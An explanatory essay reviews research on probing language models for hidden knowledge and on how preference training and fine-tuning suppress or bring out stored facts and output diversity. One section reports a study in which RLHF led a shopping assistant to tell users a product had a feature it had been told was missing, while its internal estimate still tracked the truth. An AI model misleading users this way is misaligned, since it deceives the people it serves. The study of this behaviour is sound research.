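At each layer and each position in a text, a language model computes a list of a few thousand numbers, its internal state at that point. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from this list, such as whether an answer is correct. To train one, researchers give the model questions with answers attached, label each answer as correct or incorrect, and record the state $h(q,a)$ at the end of the answer. The usual probe multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds up the results and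 turns the sum into a probability:

$$s(q,a) = \sigma\big(w^\top h(q,a) + b\big).$$

Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, not the language model. Researchers then test the probe on new questions, often by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, detected errors better than earlier methods by using probes that read the model's internal state at the exact words of the answer (at "Paris", for example, rather than at the end of the sentence). Their probes generalized only across tasks that require the same skill, which is evidence against a single truth signal that works everywhere. Servedio (2025) criticises many studies of this kind for using synthetic statements, which are less realistic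 than a model's own mistakes.

A successful probe shows that the state contains enough information to predict the property, but not why the probe succeeds. A probe with thousands of weights can fit patterns unrelated to the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the standard check for this, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. Researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. If the real probe gets 90% and the random one 85%, the difference, called selectivity, is only five points, so the 90% means little.

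Random labels don't rule out the possibility that a probe is only recognizing hard questions. If a model usually fails on questions about obscure songs, a probe that detects obscure songs will predict many of its errors without using any information about the answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore separates comparisons across questions from comparisons between answers to the same question. Early in a model's reasoning, internal states added little to predictions across questions once those predictions accounted for difficulty, but they still helped distinguish between two answers to the same question.

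### Ranking the possible answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, built their definition of knowledge on comparisons within a question. Let $A$ be the correct answers to question $q$ in all their wordings, $W$ the plausible wrong answers, and $S$ any method of scoring an answer. The model's knowledge of the question is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

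$$K(q;S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{a' \in W} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,a')\big].$$

They compute $K$ with scores based on the model's output probabilities, and separately with a probe on its internal states. If the probe gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every output score they try, they conclude that the model has hidden knowledge.

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 9B, including the probability that the model labels an answer correct when given the question and answer together.

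| Candidate answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. When the answers are ranked by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" beats three incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so $K$ is 3/8. When the model judges the answers itself, "Volvo Buses" beats three and ties with "BMW Group", which counts as a failure, while "Volvo" beats two, so $K$ is 5/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four incorrect ones. $K$ depends only on the order, so it is 1 even though the probe gives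 each correct answer less than a 50% chance of being correct.

Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. All three were instruction-tuned, so the results can't show whether post-training created the gap. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author, because such answers are hard to guess. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They trained the probe on one correct and one incorrect answer to each of 2,000 separate questions, all of which the model could answer.

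The probe gave a higher $K$ than any output score for every model and every type of question, by a relative 40% on average. If the best output score gave a $K$ of 0.50, for example, a 40% gap would put the probe at 0.70. The gap does not mean that the model stored 40% more facts than it could state. It averaged 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The best output score was always the model's own judgement of the answer, so anyone can get part of what the models fail to write by asking them to check a suggested answer.

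For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also never produced a rewording of the correct answer and gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

Luck could explain some of these cases. The 1,000 samples for the Volvo question contained only five different answers, and with so few alternatives, even random scores would often rank the correct answer first. But the totals that Gekhman and colleagues report for spouse questions imply an average of more than 200 different wrong answers per question, which makes luck a much less likely explanation there.

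The training data may also have given the probe a shortcut. The correct examples were answers that exactly matched the dataset's spelling, while the incorrect ones were sampled at temperature 2, which tends to produce odd or garbled names. The probe could therefore have learned to favour well-formed names, which would give the correct answer that the researchers added an advantage over some of the sampled ones. This could explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain the order of "Volvo" and "BMW", since both are well-formed names.

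The probe is also limited because it sees the answer together with the question. Like a multiple-choice test, it measures whether the model can recognise an answer, which may require only a link from the answer back to the question. The correct spouse may also stand out because the two people share a country and a profession. A high $K$ is therefore good evidence that the model stores relevant information, but weaker evidence that it stores the fact in a form it could recall.

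### Another model's states

If a probe detects a model's knowledge about its own answers, it should predict their correctness better from that model's states than from another's. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They recorded each model's state at the end of a question, before any answer. They then trained one probe to predict from Llama's state whether Llama would answer correctly, another to predict Llama's correctness from Gemma's state, and so on for every pair.

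On the full test sets, the other models' states were about as useful as the model's own for all three models in maths and for two of the three on factual questions. Much of the signal came from the question itself. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced factual questions to their names and nouns, the probes kept a substantial part of their accuracy, presumably because a model does better on questions about familiar names.

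The models' answers were also right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that reads Gemma's state can predict Llama's success fairly well by predicting Gemma's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore retested the probes on only the questions that one model of a pair got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own states predicted its success better than the other model's states did. This held for all three models on all three factual datasets, but still not in maths. The advantage appeared roughly a third of the way through the network and grew in later layers, as one would expect if it came from recalling facts.

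The advantage was small, about 5% of the gap between the best rival probe and a perfect score. In a rerun that added the larger Qwen3 32B, the reported figures imply an AUC of about 0.53 for Gemma's own states on the trivia questions where the models disagreed, hardly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

This doesn't contradict *Inside-Out*, because these probes weren't given an answer. They could predict whether a model would succeed but couldn't identify which answer was right. But many claims that models "know" when they are wrong rest on this kind of prediction, and most of what it detects is available without looking inside the model being tested.

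Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, add that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. When a wrong answer comes from an association the model has learned, the states look much like those behind a correct answer, and the usual detection methods fail. Errors that don't come from such an association are easier to detect. A probe that catches these errors could help a model decline a question, but it would not reveal the right answer.

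### Is the knowledge already in the output?

Probes may also look good because researchers compare them with a poor reading of the model's output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) first examined the common setting in which a model writes an answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. The models had to write the conclusion of a logical argument. For a model with 4 billion weights, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947, while probes on internal states reached 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, so most of the errors were visible in the text.

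They also found that crude labels can make a probe look better than it is. When they marked answers by overlapping keywords, the visible features and the probe scored about the same, at 0.870 and 0.856. Such labels depend partly on how an answer looks, and internal states contain information about that too. This objection is weaker against *Inside-Out*, where most candidates were short names and a language model that agreed closely with human checkers marked the answers.

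To rule out visible clues, Villuri and colleagues then gave the models a finished conclusion and asked whether it followed from the premises, allowing only YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. Qwen3 0.6B answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. But a probe trained on other arguments distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964.

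Most of this information was already in the output scores. A model scores YES and NO and writes whichever scores higher. If YES leads by about six points for valid conclusions and about four for invalid ones, the model always writes YES, but anyone who sees the scores can separate the two groups by moving the cut-off from zero to five. Without a probe, the lead of YES over NO separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887.

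| | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a corrected cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the lead of YES over NO | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

Adjusting only the cut-off raised the smallest model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, because the examples moved the model's scores back to the cut-off. The largest model did worse than the middle-sized one in written answers only because 113 of its responses contained neither YES nor NO.

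The probe kept a small but real advantage over the output scores, 0.076 for the smallest model and 0.008 for the largest. Not all of the probe's success reflects logic, because a probe on the smallest model still reached 0.817 without the premises, presumably by detecting implausible conclusions. Villuri and colleagues also tested base models. The 0.6B base model already answered YES nearly every time, and the 4B base model did not, so preference training can't have caused this habit.

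Other comparisons also find little beyond the output or the prompt:

- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined internal states with everything available on the output side and gained between 0.002 and 0.06 in AUC on two tasks with Qwen and Llama models.
- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that internal states improved predictions of correctness by about three points or less over simple features of the prompt. It explains that a model decides for itself whether to refuse, so its states must encode a refusal, but whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and the model need not represent that.

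*Inside-Out* holds up better against these comparisons than most of the probing literature. Its $K$ depends only on the ranking of the answers, so a misplaced cut-off can't lower it, and its output scores include the model's own judgement. But it used only one prompt for that judgement, and a better prompt might narrow the gap.

### Can the model use what a probe reads?

Even when a probe finds extra information, the model may be unable to express it in its answers. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested eight instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights on questions whose text contradicts common sense, for example by describing a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe recovered the text-supported answer at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 53% of the time. The study used only 80 questions, and the information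 came from the prompt rather than from stored facts. A bias toward YES or NO, like the one Villuri and colleagues found, may also explain some of the errors.

Ding and Zhang then changed the states of Qwen2.5 7B. Removing the direction that the probe reads made the model's predictions for a question and its reversed version almost identical, so the model does use that direction in some way. But shifting the state along it hardly changed the answers. Copying in the entire state from a similar question that agreed with common sense corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. A probe can therefore find a signal that influences the model but doesn't control its answer.

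Ruscio and Thompson, in *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode*, looked for stored facts in the same way. They asked eight base and instruction-tuned models about people, places and works. When a model chose the wrong first token for its answer, they applied its output matrix to the states in its middle layers. In 23% to 42% of these failures, the right token scored higher there than the first tokens of up to eight answers to similar questions. A trained probe found the right token in 27% to 31% of failures, compared with 10% to 15% for a probe trained on random labels.

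Two of the models were tested in both base and tuned versions. For Llama 3.2 3B, the output matrix found the right token in 41.8% of the base version's failures and 37.3% of the tuned version's. For Qwen2.5 3B, the figures were 23.2% and 25.6%. These pairs give no sign that post-training created or eliminated the gap.

Raising the right token's score usually fails to correct the full answer, which suggests that the model was not close to giving it. Ruscio and Thompson raised the score to a level typical of the model's successes. The token then ranked first in 83% to 92% of failures, but the complete answer was correct in only 30% to 38%. Failures in which the right token had been readable were, if anything, harder to correct than others that started from a similar position. The method also needs the correct answer in advance, so it can't serve as a remedy.

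Their best evidence for usable knowledge comes from copying internal states rather than from a probe. For each model, they found 18 to 45 cases in which it answered a question correctly with one prompt layout but not with another. They then copied the state about three quarters of the way through the network from the successful layout into the failing one. This produced the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the state came from a different question. In all these cases, however, changing the prompt layout was already enough to get the correct answer.

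A trained probe may also contribute knowledge of its own. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear probe fitted to internal states with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did. The study covered models with 1 to 70 billion weights and concludes that they hold more knowledge than their answers show. But if the states record only that a region is rural and has an ageing population, the labelled examples can teach the probe how those traits relate to unemployment. The probe will then give a good estimate that the language model never stored. The study partly addresses this by showing that training the probe on other statistics also helped, without any labels for the statistic being estimated. Even then, the probe may have learned how such statistics tend to vary together.

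*Inside-Out* is less open to this criticism, because its training and test questions covered different facts and doubling the number of training questions barely improved the probe. Its probe mainly adds a way of reading the states, and the language model itself may lack that ability.

Gekhman and colleagues also measured how much the probe could improve the model's answers. With greedy decoding, the model answered 21.2% of their questions correctly. Sampling 1,000 answers per question and choosing the one that the probe ranked highest raised this to 23.7%. When they added the correct answer to the sets of candidates that lacked it, the figure rose to 32.0%, but a user can't do that without already knowing the answer.

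## What does training on human preferences bring out, and what does it suppress?

A probe selects among a model's possible answers without changing its weights. RLHF trains a similar selection into the weights by making the answers that people prefer more likely. This can bring out a correct answer that the model rarely gives, but can also leave it rare if raters like a wrong answer just as much.

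### The policy that RLHF aims at

Take the RLHF objective for a single prompt $x$. Researchers call the model's probabilities for all possible responses its policy, $\pi$. If we write $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, the objective becomes

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

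Only the last divergence depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the target of RLHF, like that of DPO, is the old probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of 0.001 and a plausible wrong answer 0.6. After ideal training, the ratio between them is

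$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{right})}{\pi^*(\text{wrong})} = \frac{0.001}{0.6}\; e^{(r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{wrong}})/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the right answer becomes as likely as the wrong one when its reward is higher by $0.1 \times \ln 600$, or about 0.64. The reward model produces that difference when raters prefer the right answer in 65% of comparisons. If they prefer it in 75%, it becomes 98 times as likely as the wrong one. A modest majority of raters can therefore bring out an answer that the model almost never gave before.

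If raters can't tell the two answers apart, the rewards are equal and the ratio stays at 600 to 1 against the correct answer. If 60% of them prefer the wrong answer because it sounds better, the ratio grows to about 35,000 to 1. The ratio also depends on the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 1$, 99.8% of raters would have to prefer the correct answer for it to become as likely as the wrong one.

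This is a problem for obscure facts, which models most often store but fail to recall and which raters are least likely to know.

Real training also falls short of $\pi^*$. If the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.001, that answer has only a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16 samples, and training can't reinforce it unless it appears. The reward model must then score it correctly, and reward models often fail to generalize to tests of truthfulness. But the formula treats every prompt separately, while real training changes weights that all prompts share. Rewarding careful answers on subjects the raters know may therefore make the model more accurate on subjects the raters know nothing about.

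### Raters' taste for typical text

So far, raters who see no difference in quality have had no preference. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour familiar and predictable text even then. They model the reward as

$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + u(x,y),$$

plus noise, where $u$ is the response's real quality and $\alpha$ measures the taste for text that a base model finds likely. To estimate $\alpha$, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from a public dataset. In each pair, raters had judged the two responses equally correct. The likelier response still tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's. Not all of this has to be bias, since equally correct responses can differ in clarity and clear writing may also be more predictable.

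Putting this reward into the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{u(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, then $\gamma$ is 2 and training squares the old probabilities. The ratio of 600 to 1 becomes 360,000 to 1, even though no rater prefers the wrong answer for its content. (The measured values of $\alpha$ rest on a rating scale and an average per token, so they don't fit directly into this example.)

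Sharpening of this kind also damages calibration. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. If $\gamma$ is 2 and there are two possible answers, a 70% probability becomes 84%, but the answer is still right only 70% of the time. Chaudhari and colleagues write that pretrained models are often well calibrated and that RLHF models may lose this calibration, because training shifts their probabilities towards the more likely answers.

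In this idealised case, no information is lost. Squaring the probabilities doesn't change the order of the answers, and a temperature of 2 would exactly restore the original probabilities of one-token answers. Real preference training also changes the rewards for content, which no single temperature can reverse.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) treats a loss of variety as another form of miscalibration. When a question has many good answers, a well-calibrated model should spread its probability over them.

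### Where the variety goes

Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduces variety both among responses to one prompt and across prompts, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, who wrote that paper, measured the loss at each stage of training in the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 models. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they sampled 16 responses and measured how far apart these were in meaning. The table shows the share of the base model's diversity that remained.

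| Olmo 3 7B | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think version | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct version | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | – | – | 93% |

Preference training was a large cause of the loss in only one of the two versions. The Think version had already lost most of its variety in SFT, probably because all its example responses came from just two other models. The Instruct version started from the Think version after SFT and trained on examples from more sources, which brought some of the variety back. (The reinforcement learning here used checkable rewards.)

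Other results differ on which stage reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. In Zhang and colleagues' test with poems, diversity fell from 45.4% in the base version of a 70-billion-weight Tülu 3 model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. Raters' preference for typical text can't explain the larger drop, which came with SFT, because SFT uses no preference ratings.

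SFT narrows a model in a different way. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the SFT loss raises the score of the token in the example and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. If the example says "I like coffee", training makes "tea" less likely, although nothing is wrong with "tea". The loss keeps doing this until the example's token has all the probability.

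Whether this happens in practice depends on the examples and on how long training lasts. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models' output starts out more varied than the texts they should imitate, and that SFT can correct either too much or too little variety. The examples can also have very specific effects. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

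### When narrowing helps

A model's responses can become less varied because it gives fewer wrong answers, which is an improvement. To separate this from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again using only the correct responses. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, 38% of the loss remained, so most of the lost variety had come from wrong programs. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, 83% remained.

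In their GSM8K results, the base model solved 56% of the problems with greedy decoding, and the finished Think model solved 93%. With 16 samples per problem, however, every version had at least one correct answer for 94% to 97% of problems. Post-training therefore made the model far more reliable without making many more problems solvable. This helps most users, who read only one answer, but someone who can check 16 gains almost nothing. The comparison covers all of post-training, so we can't say how much of the gain came from preference training.

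OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT allows a cleaner comparison, because it also gives results for a version trained with SFT alone. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3 scored 22%, the SFT version 21% and the RLHF version 41%. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, GPT-3 made something up in 41% of cases, the SFT version in 8% and the RLHF version in 17%. So RLHF helped the model avoid common misconceptions but reversed part of SFT's reduction in made-up information. These models date from 2022, and the size of the effects may be very different now. Lambert says that preference training in current models mainly changes style, with a smaller gain in capabilities.

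According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Liu found that after preference training, between 40% and 79% of TruthfulQA questions drew responses that all had the same meaning. This consistency is useful if the shared answer is right. If it is wrong, asking again won't help, whereas a base model might give the correct answer on a later attempt.

### Games, random numbers and poems

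Some tasks require a model to be unpredictable. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions. When asked for a random number from 0 to 10, all the post-trained versions gave 7 far too often. The base models also gave 7 most often, but their answers were much closer to uniform. Post-training seems to have exaggerated a human habit of picking 7 that the models had already learned in pretraining.

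They also had the models play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors, and a game in which the model hides and an opponent searches one spot. The opponent could see the model's probabilities and played the best reply to the model's most likely move.

| 70-billion-weight models | Rock-paper-scissors: wins minus losses | Hiding: rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −15.0 points | 75.5% |
| Tülu, SFT only | −21.3 points | 53.1% |
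| Tülu, SFT and DPO | −34.0 points | 34.9% |
| Tülu, full training | −33.6 points | 33.2% |
| Meta's Instruct version | −50.1 points | 31.0% |

Perfectly random play would score 0 in the first game and win about 86% of rounds in the second. SFT and DPO each made the Tülu model more predictable. These numbers overstate the practical disadvantage, because a human opponent can't read the model's probabilities. A model that can run a program also doesn't need to be random itself, since the program can choose its moves.

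In one set of contests between poems, human judges rated a base model's poem the most original on all four topics, but never the most pleasant. The judges' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). The test was small, with only four topics and five poems per model on each, but it suggests why training on preferences might make originality rarer even when the model is capable of it.

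### Claims that go beyond the model's own estimates

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a case in which raters reward answers they cannot check. A simulated shopping assistant helped a user choose among three products, and the user could see only the prices. The researchers controlled what the assistant was told about a feature the user wanted in the cheapest product. They compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

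| What the assistant was told | Claims the feature is present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The formula for $\pi^*$ predicts trouble in this situation. If a user can't tell whether the claim is true, a "yes" pleases them more than a "no" whether or not it is true, so RLHF makes "yes" more likely either way. After training, over 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase.

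To find out whether the model had become confused, Liang and colleagues also asked it multiple-choice questions about the feature and used the probability of its answer as its internal estimate $p$. They compared this with its claim $y$, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", and defined an index of indifference to truth:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |\text{corr}(p, y)|.$$

The index is 0 if claims follow the estimates perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model still tracked the truth but had become less inclined to report it.

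Part of the rise may come from a change in how often the model answers "yes", because a claim that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with anything. The small Qwen model that called every logical conclusion valid had a similar bias. Either explanation implies that the information was still in the model.

The assistant received its information in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't measure recall of stored facts. The reward was also unusually easy to exploit. On two broader sets of questions, one about products and advice and one about politics, RLHF increased the frequency of misleading language by only about 4 to 10 points. Developers should see less of the problem if raters can look up claims or give their ratings after using the product.

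### Suppressed or lost?

Some of what post-training suppresses comes back with a different prompt. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five responses with a probability for each, instead of a single response. They reason that a narrowed model answers a request for one joke with its most typical joke, but a request for a distribution of jokes with its most typical distribution, which is varied. After DPO, the Tülu model's poems had 24% of the base model's diversity when the prompt asked for a single response and 67% when it asked for several with probabilities.

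In their clearest example, which concerns facts, they asked for the name of a US state, and the answers were mostly a few large states such as California and Texas. With the new prompt, the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote down came close to how often each state appears in a large pretraining corpus, so it had plainly not forgotten the missing states. Over 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, the new prompt brought out more of the correct answers, and nearly everything the models listed was still right.

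Asking for several responses at once may account for much of this. Human judges rated the variety of the jokes at 1.83 out of 4 when each request was for one joke, 2.93 when it was for five, and 3.01 when it was for five with their probabilities. Similarly, when West and Potts asked for ten random numbers at a time, the numbers were much more evenly distributed, though the post-trained models repeated numbers far less often than they would by chance.

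Karouzos and colleagues are more pessimistic and argue that changes at the time of use can't restore the lost variety on their own. They tested this by switching off the Think model's thinking, which left its answers just as similar and often less accurate. That result doesn't show that asking for several different answers would fail too.

Prompting has limits, however. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned models to consistently favour one side in everyday decisions where two values conflict, such as individual freedom and loyalty to a group. At first, the models could still choose the other side's answer when prompted to. With further training they failed more often, including on subjects the training had not covered. This happened with SFT, RLHF and DPO, and a weaker KL penalty made it worse in RLHF and DPO.

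The models mostly weren't refusing, since they also failed when Dierking and colleagues described one side's values and asked which of two answers matched them. By the end of SFT, Llama 3.1 scored close to zero on both tests. A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that the model no longer understood the other side.

Dierking and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the model further to match answers to values, without any instructions to adopt a side. Both scores rose above 90% on new questions after a few updates, and the model mostly kept its trained default. This fast recovery suggests that the ability was still in the weights, though a simple task might also be quick to relearn. The two tests used similar wording, which probably helped. The multiple-choice format may also have exaggerated the loss, because some models that could no longer pick the other side's answer could still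 argue for it in their own words.

Post-training may have erased some knowledge, though a failed prompt does not prove it. Li and colleagues link lost variety to forgetting, arguing that a model that keeps alternative answers probably has to keep the knowledge behind them. They changed SFT so that it stops raising the probability of the example's token once that token is the most likely one. This preserved more variety and reduced the damage to the model's other abilities by 83%. The change also keeps the weights closer to their starting values, which could reduce forgetting even if variety plays no part.

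### Testing base models as well as chat models

If preference training can hide an ability, tests of the finished model may miss it. A chess program rewarded by raters for close games and penalised for winning would lose most of its games and have a low chess rating, even though it would need to play very well to keep those games close. By this argument, developers who test for dangerous abilities should test the base model too.

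But base models are poor subjects for many such tests. Developers want their models to program well and complete long tasks, so post-training is much more likely to strengthen these abilities than to hide them. On GSM8K, a tester who took one answer per problem would have badly underestimated the base model but hardly underestimated the finished model. The concern is more serious for abilities that post-training discourages, such as helping with weapons or cybercrime. On these tasks, a base model may fail because it doesn't follow the request, and a chat model may fail because it refuses.

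A helpful-only model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, avoids both problems. *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends giving outside evaluators at least this kind of model, and ideally the means to fine-tune it. Dierking and colleagues' results support giving evaluators fine-tuning access, since fine-tuning brought back an ability that prompts could not elicit. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that companies should publish results from before and after they add safety measures, and finds that they rarely publish both.

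Even a helpful-only model may do worse than its base model at tasks that appear in pretraining text in a form very different from conversation. For example, most written chess games are bare lists of moves, so an unfinished list may draw out better play than a request for the next move. In informal experiments in 2024, this kind of prompt affected how well models played, but those results are weak evidence about current models. A tester with access to the base model can easily check this by giving it the first twenty moves of a game and letting it continue.

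## Which fine-tuning data bring out more stored knowledge?

The choice of fine-tuning examples affects how many of its stored facts a model states, even when all the examples are true and have the same format. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,920 questions about facts it half knew, and the model then scored 58% on new questions. It scored 45% when fine-tuned on the same number of questions about facts it didn't know. But the choice of examples only helps if pretraining stored the facts in a form that fine-tuning can bring out.

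### Memorised text that fine-tuning can't reach

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so the researchers knew every text in which a fact had appeared. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work in six sentences. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

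When each person had only one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models memorised the text almost perfectly. After fine-tuning on questions, they answered nearly all the questions about the first half of the people, but only 9.7% of those about the second half. For the second half, they did best on birth dates (33%), which always came right after the name. Neither a larger model that had seen the biographies 1,350 times nor a wide range of fine-tuning settings solved the problem.

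When each person had five biographies with different wordings and sentence orders, accuracy rose to 96.6%. It was 41% when only the wording varied, and 70% when each person had five copies of the same six sentences in different orders.

Probes on the models' internal states suggest why. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe could hardly predict the employer until just before the employer's name, where it was always right. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from all the preceding text, including the birth date and university, instead of linking the employer to the person. A question that contains only the person's name lacks those cues. In the model trained on five varied biographies, the probe could predict almost all the attributes before the text mentioned any of them.

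The first model had stored a link from the biography's text to the employer, and I doubt we should call this knowledge about the person. It still counts as having encoded the employer by the usual test, because it could complete the biography. Some of the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues counted may be of this kind, but not the many that models overcame by thinking, without being shown the article.

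A model trained on the web should have this problem less often. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each. This raised accuracy for the people with only one biography from 4.4% to 86.8%, though the fine-tuning included no questions about them. Adding general text instead did not have this effect. Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training also helped, giving 86.6% accuracy for the other half with one biography each. In Jang and colleagues' experiment with invented capitals, practice with some facts also made others accessible.

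### Why obscure facts make poor examples

Some facts make better training examples than others, even when the model can state all of them in their original form. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) found that fine-tuning on little-known facts led to 5% to 10% lower factual accuracy than fine-tuning on better-known ones.

Their explanation is that a model can answer a question in two ways. When asked for a person's occupation, it can recall what it has stored about that person, or it can ignore the name and give a common occupation, such as "actor". They worked this out mathematically for a network with a single layer that reads two tokens, the subject's name $s$ and a token $p$ for the type of question. In simplified notation, the score of an answer $a$ is

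$$z(a) = \alpha\, v_s(a) + (1-\alpha)\, v_p(a),$$

where $v_s(a)$ is the support the name gives to the answer, $v_p(a)$ is the support the question type gives, and $\alpha$ is the share of attention that goes to the name. For the correct answer, Ghosal and colleagues call $v_s(a)$ the fact's salience, and they prove a lower bound on it that grows with the number of times the fact appears in pretraining.

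Suppose an obscure journalist's name gives "journalist" a support of 4, and the question type gives "actor" a support of 3. With $\alpha = 0.5$, "journalist" wins by 2 to 1.5. If $\alpha$ drops to 0.4, "actor" wins by 1.8 to 1.6, even though the weights that store the fact have not changed. If a famous journalist's name gives "journalist" a support of 10, the answer stays correct until $\alpha$ falls below 0.23.

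Fine-tuning changes $\alpha$ because each example moves attention towards whichever token contributes more to the correct answer. If an obscure actor's name gives "actor" a support of only 2, the question type contributes more, so attention moves away from the name. If the actor is famous, attention moves towards the name. All questions about occupations share the same question type, so each change affects the answers to all of them. After many examples about obscure actors, the model may call the obscure journalist an actor too.

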